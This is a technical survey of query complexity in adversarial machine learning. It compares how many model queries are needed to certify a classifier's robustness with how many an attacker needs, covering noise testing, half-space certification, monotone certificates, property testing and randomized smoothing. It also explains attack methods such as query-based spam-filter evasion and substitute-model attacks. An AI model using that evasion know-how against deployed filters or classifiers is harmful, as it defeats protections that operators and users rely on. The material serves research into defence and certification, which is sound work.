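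Sutton and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. For three collections of small images, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. They also tested ResNet50 and VGG19, two older networks that others had trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For each image, they used gradients, which show how the model's loss changes with each input value, to look for the smallest change that caused an error. They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, drawn from balls several times as large as that change. The table gives their results on images not used for training. The noise columns show the share of vulnerable images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error.

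| Images | Vulnerable to the attack | Noise radius 2× | Noise radius 5× | Noise radius 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

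A tester who tried 2,000 random perturbations on each CIFAR-10 picture, at five times the size of the smallest known attack, would have missed about 97 percent of the vulnerable pictures. This is a generous measure, because it counts a picture as detected if even one of the 2,000 perturbations causes an error. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture of an aeroplane that the network got wrong after only 4 of 2,000 perturbations.

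The theorem for flat boundaries predicts much less success for noise than the experiments found. For noise five times as large as the attack on CIFAR-10, it gives a chance below 10^−24 that any of 2,000 perturbations crosses the boundary, but at least one did for 2.57 percent of the images. Either the networks' boundaries bend towards the images in other directions, or the attack often failed to find the nearest boundary. The measurements support the claim that noise is a poor detector, but not the use of the theorem's numbers as estimates for real networks.

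The effect also depends on a gap between typical inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that if this gap shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, the chance of an error under random noise stays above a fixed constant. They regard such a classifier as undesirable because tiny changes would constantly alter its answers. They also argue that their result shows certification methods based on added noise to be inefficient, although randomised smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier and doesn't have to find the original's failures.

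### What more informative answers change

All these counts are based on the assumption that a pass gives very little information about the rest of the perturbation set. The table shows how much smaller the counts are when each answer gives more information.

| What is hidden | Queries needed | Additional information | Queries that are then enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius R/10, 10 dimensions | at least 3.5 billion | the score at each point is its distance from the ball's centre | 11 |
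| Dip of 0.01 in a score with L = 2, 10 dimensions | 10^20 | the score is convex and the tester sees gradients | about 100,000 |
| Flat boundary touching the ball, 100 dimensions, γ = 0.1 | at least 2 × 10^37 | the tester sees a linear score instead of a label | 101 |

Solving equations reduces the number of queries needed for the ball and the flat boundary. In ten dimensions, distances from 11 suitably chosen points determine the ball's centre. A linear score in 100 dimensions has 100 weights and a constant, so 101 suitably chosen queries determine them. With gradients, a single query is enough. Sutton and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier the gradient points exactly in the direction of the best attack.

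Gradients alone don't help a tester find the dip. The score is flat everywhere outside it, so every gradient there is zero and the 10^20 bound still holds. The tester also needs to know that the function is convex. The graph of a convex function never goes below its tangents, so a gradient at one point limits how low the function can be everywhere else, and a zero gradient rules out a dip anywhere.

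The subgradient method uses this by repeatedly stepping against the gradient. Nesterov's analysis shows that it gets within ε of the minimum after about (DL/ε)² steps, where D is the straight-line distance from the starting point to the minimum. If the method starts in the middle of the ten-dimensional cube, D is at most 1.58, which gives about 100,000 steps for L = 2 and ε = 0.01. If D, L and ε are fixed, the number of steps doesn't depend on the dimension, which *ORF523* (2013), a set of Princeton lecture notes, calls "astonishing". The notes credit Nemirovski and Yudin with the first matching lower bound for convex functions. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta, 2014) describes a second regime for high accuracy, in which the best methods need on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries.

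Convexity can help even a tester who sees only labels. Nelson and colleagues show that if the set of inputs that get past a filter is convex, and the attacker already knows one of them, a randomised search finds a nearly minimal change with on the order of d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The hidden ball of radius R/10 is also convex, but the tester can't start this search without knowing a point inside the ball, and finding that first failure takes almost all of the 3.5 billion queries.

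Neural networks' scores are generally not convex, so the guarantee of 100,000 steps doesn't apply to them. But Sutton and colleagues' gradient attack succeeded on about 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so near most of those pictures the slope of the score was enough to lead an attacker to a failure.

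## Which classifiers can an outsider certify with few queries?

An outsider who sees only a model's labels can certify it with few queries if its class is so restricted that a few labels determine all the others nearby. Ashtiani and colleagues looked for such classes, starting with half-planes, which divide the plane along a straight line. Their certifier may query any point in the plane, even outside the perturbation set.

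### A diamond, a disc and a single point

Suppose the sizes of the changes to an input's two coordinates may add up to at most 1. The perturbation set of x is then a diamond, and the certifier queries x and the diamond's four corners. If a corner's label differs from that of x, then x is in the margin region. If all five labels agree, the whole diamond has that label, because the classifier's boundary is a line and each side of a line is convex. Each input therefore takes five queries, so estimating the robust loss to within five percentage points from 738 sampled inputs takes 3,690 queries.

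If the perturbation set is a disc of radius 1 instead, no finite number of queries is enough. The proof uses an opponent who, like Nesterov's, chooses a line only after the certifier has stopped. With x at the origin and the unknown line written as ax + by + 1 = 0, the pair (a, b) is a point in a second plane. The line's distance from the origin is 1/√(a² + b²), so the line misses the disc exactly when (a, b) lies inside the unit circle.

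A query at (p, q) reveals only whether pa + qb + 1 is positive, which shows which side of a straight line in the second plane the hidden point is on. After any finite number of queries, these lines divide the plane into pieces, at least one of which contains an arc of the circle. The opponent answers so that the hidden point stays in such a piece. When the certifier gives a verdict, the opponent picks a point in that piece on whichever side of the circle makes the verdict wrong.

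Ashtiani and colleagues prove this only for deterministic certifiers, but placing the point at random extends the result to randomised ones. Across all possible answers, a deterministic procedure with at most m queries has fewer than 2^m possible cuts. If two points lie on either side of the circle at a random angle and are close enough together, almost certainly none of these cuts will separate them.

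This is a worst-case result, because Ashtiani and colleagues require a certifier to succeed for every data distribution. Their proof puts all the data at one input whose disc the line almost touches. If inputs are instead uniform on a square with sides of length 10, a tester can start by querying the corners of a slightly larger square, with sides of length 12, that contains every input's disc. If the four labels agree, no disc crosses the line. Otherwise, a binary search with 14 queries on each of the two sides the line crosses locates it to within 0.001. The only doubtful inputs are then those whose distance from the line is within 0.001 of 1, which make up less than 0.1 percent of all inputs, so 32 queries are enough to measure the margin region almost exactly.

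Tolerant certification also avoids the problem. It allows either answer when the line passes at a distance between 1 and 1 + γ from x. The certifier queries x and the n corners of a regular polygon inscribed in the circle of radius 1 + γ around x. The polygon contains the disc of radius 1 if (1 + γ)·cos(π/n) ≥ 1. If every corner has the same label as x, the disc is safe, and if any corner has a different label, that corner is a failure within 1 + γ. This takes 8 corners for γ = 0.1, 23 for γ = 0.01 and 223 for γ = 0.0001, which fits Ashtiani and colleagues' bound of about π/√γ.

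Tolerance doesn't help with single-point classifiers, which return 1 at one point p and 0 everywhere else. Until the certifier queries p, every answer is 0, so the certifier can't tell whether p is inside the disc or far away. If p is placed at random in the disc, the certifier has zero probability of finding it with a finite number of queries. Yet in the square, p would make about 3 percent of inputs vulnerable, because every input within distance 1 of p has a failure in its disc.

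This class has VC dimension 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way, and it largely determines how many examples ordinary learning requires. Half-planes are easier to certify than this class even though they are harder to learn, with a VC dimension of 3.

### Witness sets

The certifier can list the corners of the diamond before seeing any labels. Ashtiani and colleagues call a set of points a witness set for x if, for every classifier in the class, their labels determine whether x is in the margin region.

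Suppose x has label 0. A classifier in the class may give label 1 to some piece of the perturbation set, so the witness set needs at least one point in every piece that could occur. The same must hold with the labels reversed. Their Theorem 23 states that a finite witness set exists if only finitely many pieces are smallest, meaning that they contain no other piece, because one point from each of these is enough.

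For half-planes and the diamond, the smallest pieces are the four corners. For half-planes and a disc, there are infinitely many smallest pieces, because a line can touch the disc at any point of its edge. For single-point classifiers, every point of the disc is a smallest piece. The proof also needs every piece to contain a smallest one, a condition missing from the theorem. Without it, the theorem would fail for a disc that excludes its edge. Every piece that a line cuts off such a disc contains a smaller one, so there are no smallest pieces, but half-planes are still impossible to certify.

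If an attacker's fixed list of queries always finds a failure when one exists, the list also provides a witness set of the same size. Ashtiani and colleagues use attackers that need few queries to show that some classes can be learned robustly from few samples.

### A hyperplane in many dimensions

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, or hyperplane. In d dimensions, the diamond has 2d corners, so certifying an input takes 2d + 1 queries. Certifying over the ball is harder, and the number of queries needed depends on where the tester may query.

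Put x at the origin. Along the i-th axis, in one direction or the other, the label changes at some distance tᵢ, or never changes, in which case 1/tᵢ counts as 0. The distance D from x to the hyperplane satisfies

1/D² = 1/t₁² + 1/t₂² + … + 1/t_d².

A tolerant certifier must tell D ≤ 1 from D > 1 + γ, so it must tell values of 1/D that are at least 1 from values below 1/(1 + γ). If each 1/tᵢ is off by at most η, then 1/D is off by at most η√d. Half the gap between the two cases is γ/(2(1 + γ)), so it is enough to take

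η = γ/(2(1 + γ)√d).

For γ = 0.1 in 100 dimensions, η is about 0.0045. On each axis, the tester queries both directions at distance 1 and at distance 1/η, which is 220. If the label changes within distance 1, the test ends. If the label hasn't changed by 220, the tester counts 1/tᵢ as 0. Otherwise, seven bisection steps find 1/tᵢ accurately enough. The tester therefore uses at most 11 queries per axis, or 1,101 in total including the query at x. By the cap-covering argument, a tester who must stay within 1.1 of x needs at least 2 × 10^37 queries.

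The number of queries grows roughly as d·log(d/γ), which gives about 43,000 for an image with 3,072 values. Choosing queries adaptively helps even in the plane when the tolerance γ is small. At γ = 0.0001, the adaptive method takes 37 queries, while the polygon method takes 224.

Freely chosen queries have the same advantage in learning half-spaces. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) gives an algorithm that finds the direction of a hyperplane through the origin in d dimensions, to accuracy ε, with on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) points out that a learner can find examples of a rare label with few queries by querying points extremely far from the origin. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) considers a learner who must label n given points. A learner who can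 query only those points may need a number of queries proportional to n, but if the learner may query other points too, the number grows only with the logarithm of n for a fixed dimension.

Distant queries help with a half-space because its boundary is a single flat surface. A neural network's boundary may be nearly flat close to x and have a completely different shape 220 radii away. The certifier's 1,101 queries would then reveal little about the ball. Much less theory exists for such models. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) describes the theory of freely chosen queries as significantly less developed than the theory of queries chosen from a given pool, especially for infinite and nonlinear classes.

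### Certificates for monotone functions

In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) study a different guarantee, for n-bit inputs. A certificate for an input x is a set of its coordinates whose values determine the label, whatever the other coordinates are. An adversary who can't change those coordinates can't change the label. The problem is to find a certificate of at most k coordinates, given that every input has one.

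That promise already rules out isolated failures. If any input receives a label, so does every input that shares its k certified bits, which is at least a fraction 2^−k of all inputs. For k = 10, about 3,000 random inputs have a 95 percent chance of including one with that label.

A function is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 in its input never changes the output from 1 to 0. A lending rule in which each bit records a point in the applicant's favour should be monotone. Suppose the rule approves x. To check whether some set of x's ones is a certificate, the tester queries the input with those ones and zeros elsewhere. If the rule approves that input, it must approve every input that contains those ones. For inputs of n = 1,000 bits and a set of ten ones, approval on this single query guarantees approval of 2^990 inputs.

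The tester still has to find the right ten coordinates. An older algorithm by Dana Angluin starts with the full set and removes unnecessary coordinates one by one, which takes up to n queries. Blanc and colleagues start with an empty set and add coordinates that strongly influence the output, which takes on the order of k⁸·log n queries.

Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose the function returns 1 exactly when k particular bits are all 1, and x is all ones. Those k bits are then the only certificate of size k. Each query has two possible answers, so distinguishing all possible sets of 10 bits out of 1,000 takes at least 78 queries. In general, this bound grows as k·log n. The upper bound was far from practical, because its k⁸ factor is 100 million for k = 10. Ignoring constants, Angluin's algorithm would need fewer queries until n reached several billion.

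*An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) closed the gap with a simple search. The tester takes the 1s of x in order and uses binary search to find the shortest initial run that still gives output 1. The last 1 in that run is essential, so the tester keeps it and repeats the search on the 1s before it. This ends after at most k rounds and takes about k·(log₂ n + 1) queries, or 110 in the example.

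Finding the shortest certificate for an input can take far more queries than finding one that is slightly longer. In Gupta and Manoj's hard case, the function returns 1 if the input has more than k ones and 0 if it has fewer. If the input has exactly k ones, the function returns 1 only when they occupy a single hidden set of positions. When the input is all ones, any k + 1 coordinates form a certificate, but only the hidden set is a certificate of size k. Finding it with probability above 1/2 takes about 10^23 queries for k = 10 and inputs of n = 1,000 coordinates.

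Without monotonicity, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with k. Blanc and colleagues use a function that returns 1 only when k hidden bits have k hidden values. Each query has a 2^−k chance of returning 1, and until one does, the tester learns almost nothing about which bits matter. After q queries, the chance of producing a valid certificate of size k is at most q/2^k + k²/n. For k = 20 and n = 100,000, a tester therefore needs about 520,000 queries to succeed half the time, while Gupta and Manoj's algorithm for monotone functions needs at most 360. The tester must also be able to choose the queries, because certifying even monotone functions from random examples takes a number of examples exponential in k.

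Monotonicity gives much less help against an adversary who may flip any three bits. Let x be a string of 100 ones. A monotone function can return 1 on every string with at most two zeros, 0 on every string with four or more, and 1 on all but one of the strings with exactly three. To rule out such an exception, the tester has to query all 161,700 strings with three zeros, compared with 166,751 queries for an arbitrary function. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that finding the nearest input with a different label can take a number of queries exponential in the distance to that input, even for monotone models.

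### Property testing and the failures it lets through

These algorithms rely on the promise that the model belongs to the class. A supplier may describe a model as monotone or linear, but a model that falls outside the class because of a single input could produce the same outputs on every query as one that belongs to it, and receive the same certificate. Property testing studies how well queries can check whether the promise holds.

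A property tester must, with probability at least 2/3, accept any function that has the property and reject any function that is ε-far from having it, meaning that at least a fraction ε of the function's values would have to change for it to have the property. The tester may give either answer for functions in between.

Jha and Raskhodnikova (2011) introduced this problem for Lipschitz functions in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*. They set the Lipschitz constant to 1, so flipping one bit of a d-bit string changes the score by at most 1. If a score has this property, a negative score means failure, and x has a score of 4, then one query certifies that no three flips of x can cause a failure. But checking exactly whether a score has the property is computationally infeasible in general, even with the circuit that computes the score.

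The tester picks random pairs of strings that differ in one bit, and rejects if it finds a pair whose scores differ by more than 1. This works because a function that is far from Lipschitz must have many such pairs. If it is ε-far, there are at least ε·2^d/2 disjoint pairs of strings, not necessarily neighbours, whose scores differ by more than the number of bits separating them. If we turn one string of such a pair into the other by flipping only the bits where they differ, one at a time, at least one flip must change the score by more than 1.

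The difficulty is that many paths might share the same bad step. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, solve this by choosing the disjoint pairs so that their total violation is as large as possible. In their proof for monotone functions, each of these pairs then has its own bad step. Since there are d·2^(d−1) neighbouring pairs, a random neighbouring pair is bad with probability at least ε/d. They extend the method to Lipschitz functions and show that on the order of d/ε queries are enough. For d = 100, there are about 10^30 strings. With ε = 0.01 and the constants from the monotone case, the tester needs about 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 queries, for 95 percent confidence.

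Jha and Raskhodnikova proved that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to d. That is still far below the exponential number needed to find an isolated dip in a score, because the tester need not reject functions that are close to Lipschitz. A score that is 4 everywhere except for a single −6 needs only one change to become Lipschitz, so its distance from the property is 2^−100, and the tester will almost certainly accept it.

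Rare failures can raise the robust loss much more if they are scattered. Suppose one string in a million, chosen at random, has a score of −6, and all the others have a score of 4. A random pair of neighbours includes a failure with probability of about two in a million, so the model passes the test of 30,000 pairs with probability 94 percent. But an adversary who can flip up to three bits can choose among 166,751 strings, so about 15 percent of inputs have a failure within reach. The model can therefore pass the test with a robust loss of about 15 percent.

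A tester can't avoid this trade-off by choosing better queries, because the hidden-trigger bound of about 1/ε queries applies here too. Chen, De and colleagues (2024) note in *Lower Bounds for Convexity Testing* that this bound holds for essentially every non-trivial property. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) shows that for many classes of functions on n bits, about 1/ε queries are also enough once ε is below a threshold that doesn't depend on n.

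Other properties take more queries to test. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* (2025) gives a lower bound for monotonicity, the property that, when promised, lets certificates be found with few queries. A trained model might only nearly have a property, so a tester may also have to accept functions that are close to having it. For convexity, Chen and colleagues prove that such a tester needs at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))) queries if it chooses them all in advance. For Lipschitz functions, *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) gives the first non-trivial tester of this kind, which uses local filters and takes roughly 2^√d queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

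The standard model of testing treats every function that rarely returns 1 as close to the function that always returns 0. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024) uses a newer model that measures distance relative to the number of inputs with output 1, so changes to those outputs count even when such inputs are a tiny fraction of all inputs. The results so far depend strongly on the class. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) gives an efficient tester for rules that combine several AND-conditions with OR, while *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) proves a negative result for half-spaces.

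If output 1 marks a failure, a tester in this model can check whether the set of failures has a simple structure. But the tester also receives random inputs with output 1, which an outsider looking for a first failure doesn't have.

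## How many queries does an attacker need?

A certifier has to account for every failure a model might have, but a defender may only need to know how hard those failures are to exploit. If a service cuts off each customer after 1,000 queries, a flawed model can still be safe against a customer who would need more queries than that to exploit it. A high lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs therefore helps the defender, even though a high lower bound on the work of certifying the model hurts.

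### Evading a spam filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer trying to get past a filter. The spammer has an ideal message that the filter blocks and another message that gets through. Each change to the ideal message has a cost, and the spammer wants a message that gets through at close to the lowest possible cost. Lowd and Meek asked whether the spammer, who doesn't have to learn the whole filter, can find such a message with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features.

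A linear filter adds up a weight for each feature and blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. If the features vary continuously, an attacker can use binary searches to find their relative weights to any desired accuracy. These weights are enough to find the lowest-cost evasion when the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, because that evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

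With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, even for someone who knows the weights. Lowd and Meek still found an attack that uses polynomially many queries and makes at most twice the minimum number of changes.

A 2005 experiment tested the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the spammer could change 1,000 common words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries on the first filter and 10,000 on the second, and made about 11 percent more changes than necessary. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000 queries. These figures exclude runs in which the attack never found a first word that affected the label, which made up 16 percent of runs on the first filter and 28 percent on the second.

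Other filters can be much harder to evade. Suppose a filter lets through only two messages, and the spammer already has the one that requires the larger change to the original spam. Finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponential search. When the messages a filter blocks, or those it passes, form a convex set, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives attacks that use polynomially many queries without reconstructing the boundary. Nelson and colleagues' exponential bound shows that whether polynomially many queries are enough depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change.

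### An attacker who doesn't know the training data

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider the damage an attack does across a whole population of inputs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample or any random choices the algorithm made. After at most q queries, the attacker must commit to an attack, a rule that replaces each input with another within the permitted distance.

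The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as someone with full knowledge of the model could cause. That person's highest achievable error rate is the robust loss, so if it is 30 percent, the attack must cause errors on at least 15 percent of inputs. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries q with which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 99 percent over the random draw of the training sample. It is defined for a learning algorithm on a particular task rather than for a single trained model, because an attacker who knew the model would need no queries.

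### Counting the possible attacks

Let s be the largest probability, over the randomness in training, that any one fixed attack succeeds against the trained model. Głuch and Urbanke's Theorem 1 states that an attacker who may fail with probability κ needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

queries.

The proof represents the attacker's strategy as a tree. The first query is fixed, and each yes-or-no answer determines the next one. After q answers, there are at most 2^q possible endpoints, each specifying one attack. Any one of these attacks works against the trained model with probability at most s, so the chance that at least one of them works is at most 2^q·s. An attacker who succeeds with probability 1 − κ therefore needs 2^q·s ≥ 1 − κ, and taking logarithms gives the bound. Choosing queries at random doesn't help the attacker, because the same limit applies for every outcome of the random choices.

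Głuch and Urbanke derive the bound from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random outcome is. If the model's errors fall in very different places from one training sample to the next, s is small and the attacker needs more queries.

For example, suppose training always produces a model that is wrong in exactly one of 1,000 regions, each equally likely, and the attacker can move any input into any region. An attacker who knew the region would move every input there. A fixed attack can send half the inputs to one region and half to another, so it does at least half the possible damage in 2 cases out of 1,000. With s = 0.002 and κ = 0.01, the bound is log₂(495) = 8.95, so the attacker needs at least 9 queries.

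Nine queries are enough if the model's labels elsewhere depend on which region is wrong, so that each answer halves the list of candidates. That leaves at most two regions, and the attacker sends half the inputs to each. But if the only sign of the failure is a wrong label inside the region, the attacker has to test 988 regions before splitting the inputs between two of the remaining regions. The theorem counts every answer as a full bit of information, but testing one of 1,000 regions yields only about 0.01 bits on average.

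### Nearest neighbours and straight lines

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training example. In Głuch and Urbanke's first task, the two classes lie on parallel line segments of length m, a distance z apart. Each segment has about one training example per unit of length, and the adversary can move any input by z/10. This is usually too little to bring an input closer to an example on the other segment than to every example on its own. The attack can work only if the input lies between neighbouring examples on its own segment that are at least 1.79z apart.

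Long gaps occur at random places, and finding one reveals almost nothing about distant parts of the segment. The chance that a fixed attack fits the whole pattern of gaps therefore shrinks exponentially with m. The logarithm of this chance gives a lower bound on the number of queries that is proportional to m, and so to the number of training examples.

This bound applies to an attacker who aims for more damage than the definition requires. The attacker must achieve a fraction 1 − λ of the full damage, where λ depends on z, and the proof as written works only for fractions above three-quarters. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour rules behave similarly in higher dimensions.

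If a learner separates the same two segments with a straight line, an attacker can locate the line accurately with two binary searches, however many training examples the learner used. But given enough data, a learner that chooses the line with the widest margin puts it about halfway between the segments, so moving an input by z/10 can't cause an error. Głuch and Urbanke assign this case a query complexity of zero, because an attacker can do no damage. The number of queries therefore has to be read alongside the robust loss, since the nearest-neighbour rule takes many queries to attack but is less robust than the widest-margin line.

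### Concentric spheres

In the second task, inputs lie on two spheres in d dimensions, centered at the origin with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model must tell which sphere each input is on. Głuch and Urbanke consider quadratic networks, which have one hidden layer of units that square their inputs. The decision boundary of such a network is an ellipsoid. They cite a 2018 experiment in which a quadratic network trained on a million examples in 500 dimensions had an estimated error rate of 10^−20, yet an adversary who could move inputs by about 0.18 could cause errors on half of them.

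They prove a lower bound of order d for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in a single cap that covers 1 percent of one sphere and points in a random direction. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and when two caps are nearly perpendicular, no single attack can do close to the full damage on both. The success probability s therefore shrinks exponentially with d. They also give an attack on this model that does half the damage with order d queries.

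The errors of a real quadratic network fill the space between a sphere and an ellipsoid. In this case, a lower bound of order d queries is only a conjecture. Głuch and Urbanke expect order d² queries to be enough for an attack, because about d² numbers determine an ellipsoid.

The bound is also very small in practice. The proof treats two directions as nearly perpendicular if the angle between them is within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. In 500 dimensions, about 48 percent of directions fall outside that range, so the proof gives no useful bound. In 100,000 dimensions, it gives a bound of 74 queries.

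### Protection from accuracy and from added randomness

A learner with a low error rate gets some protection if its errors are unpredictable. Suppose the error rate is at most δ, the robust loss is at least η, and no input within the adversary's reach gets a wrong label in more than a fraction Cδ of training runs. A fixed attack then causes errors on at most about Cδ of inputs on average. By Markov's inequality, its chance of causing errors on η/2 of them is at most about 2Cδ/η. Substituting this for s, and allowing for the small chance that training goes unusually badly, gives Głuch and Urbanke's Theorem 4:

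q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

With C = 10, the bound is 13 queries for an error rate of one in a million and a robust loss of 20 percent, and 61 queries for an error rate of 10^−20 and a robust loss of 50 percent. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten raises the bound by only about 3.3 queries, so accuracy alone gives little protection if queries are easy to make.

A defender can also add randomness on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke use random noise and a random partition of the input space to turn any classifier into a new one with at most twice the error rate. Their defence requires the two classes to be separated by a distance Δ. If an attacker can move inputs by ρ, the attack needs at least on the order of Δ/(√d·ρ) queries, where d is the number of values in an input. Ignoring constants, for pictures with 3,072 values this guarantees 100 queries only when ρ is less than about Δ/5,500. Głuch and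 Urbanke suggest that a practical defence of this kind, with a query guarantee that grows exponentially in d, would arguably solve the problem of adversarial examples.

### Why attacking can cost so much less than certifying

These bounds grow linearly with d or m, while certification can take a number of queries exponential in the dimension. The main reason is that an attacker can succeed while missing many failures, but a certifier can't miss any. In the square from the earlier example, 32 queries locate a straight boundary to within 0.001, which is enough for an attacker to push almost every vulnerable input across it. The attacker can ignore an input whose disc almost touches the line, but the certifier has to give a verdict on it, and no finite number of queries guarantees that the verdict is correct. An attacker who had to find every failure with a fixed list of queries would lose this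 advantage, because Ashtiani and colleagues showed that such a list is also a witness set.

Some of the difference also arises because the counting argument can greatly underestimate how many queries an attacker needs. A small lower bound from this argument therefore doesn't show that an attack is easy. For the failure ball of radius R/10 hidden in a perturbation ball of radius R, in 100 dimensions, the packing argument shows that some set of at most 19^100 points includes a point in every possible failure ball. At least one of these points is therefore a failure with probability 19^−100 or more, so the counting bound can't exceed log₂(19^100), or about 425 queries. But an attacker who sees only labels needs more than 10^95 queries, almost as many as a certifier.

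### Attackers who start with more information

An attacker may be able to prepare an attack before making any queries by training substitute models on similar data and looking for input changes that fool many of them. If the best prepared attack works against a quarter of the models that training could produce, then s is at least 0.25 and Theorem 1 gives a lower bound of only 2 queries. If it works against 99 percent of them, the lower bound is 0. The bounds for the parallel segments and the spheres depend on errors that move from one training run to the next, so they don't limit attacks on a weakness that appears in every run.

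An attacker can also build a substitute by querying the target. Głuch and Urbanke based their definition partly on a 2017 attack by Papernot and colleagues, who had the target label a set of inputs, trained a new network on those labels and used that network to design adversarial inputs. The attacker makes all the queries before designing these inputs, so limiting queries afterwards would not stop the attack.

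Knowing the training data can help just as much. If the learning algorithm makes no random choices, an attacker who has the training sample can reproduce the model exactly and needs no queries. If the data are public and the only secret is a 32-bit random seed, training can produce at most 2^32 different models, so an attack designed for the most likely one succeeds with probability at least 2^−32. Theorem 1 therefore cannot guarantee more than 32 queries in this case.

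The bounds also assume that each query returns only a yes or a no. If an answer can take b values, the tree has up to b^q endpoints, and the bound shrinks by a factor of log₂ b. With a score that takes 1,024 possible values, the lower bound falls from 61 queries to 7.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure what an answer reveals in bits of information about the attacker's target. If I is the most that one answer can reveal, their bound is log₂(1/κ)/I queries. This formula fails for a yes-or-no target, because a single noiseless answer settles it, while the formula demands 7 queries for κ = 0.01. Their version for a secret with K possible values is sound if the values are equally likely:

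q ≥ ((1 − κ)·log₂ K − 1)/I.

For a million possible values and κ = 0.05, this gives 18 queries at 1 bit per answer and 1,794 at 0.01 bits. In the paper's experiments on seven language models, the number of queries that adaptive attacks needed was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information per answer.

A defender can therefore increase the number of queries an attacker needs by making the model's answers less informative. For models that return scores, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes mixing two score functions whose gradients point in conflicting directions. Its theorem gives an upper limit on the average squared gradient after T steps of a gradient-following attack, which measures how far the attack is from a point where the score is flat. The conflicting gradients raise this limit, and the paper concludes that the attacker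 needs more queries. But a higher limit only weakens the attack's guarantee and doesn't prove that the attack makes slower progress. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who use a different method.

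## What does certification by random noise cost?

If a model takes too much computation to certify, a defender can replace it with one that is easier to certify. Randomized smoothing builds such a replacement from any classifier, using only black-box access and random noise. The number of queries it needs per input grows very quickly with the radius to be certified, but not with the input's dimension.

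### A vote among noisy copies

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. To label an input x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its values, query f on the result, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above 1/2, then, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved, g returns the same label for every input closer to x than

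R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ.

The proof uses the worst base classifier f consistent with the known value of p. If an adversary moves x by δ, the noisy copies follow a Gaussian centred at x + δ, and g keeps its label as long as f gives that label to more than half of the copies. Let A be the set of points to which f gives this label. A had probability p before the move, and the worst A is the one that loses the most probability.

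The ratio of the new density to the old one at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. To make A's new probability as small as possible, we therefore fill A with the points that lie furthest back. This gives a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move the boundary is closer by the length of δ, so A has probability

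Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

which is above 1/2 exactly when |δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p). With two labels, the same half-space shows that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more than p, because for any longer δ this base classifier has the same p and its vote changes.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then count how many of 100,000 fresh copies receive it. From that count they compute a lower confidence bound, which exceeds p with probability at most α = 0.001. If 99,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 2.29σ.

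### Why the exponential search disappears

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Finding a ball of radius R/10 where f fails can take 10^95 queries in 100 dimensions, and smoothing doesn't find it either. The noisy copies almost never land in the ball, so it barely affects the vote. The base classifier may even be wrong at x itself while g is right. The certificate is therefore useful only if the operator deploys g instead of f.

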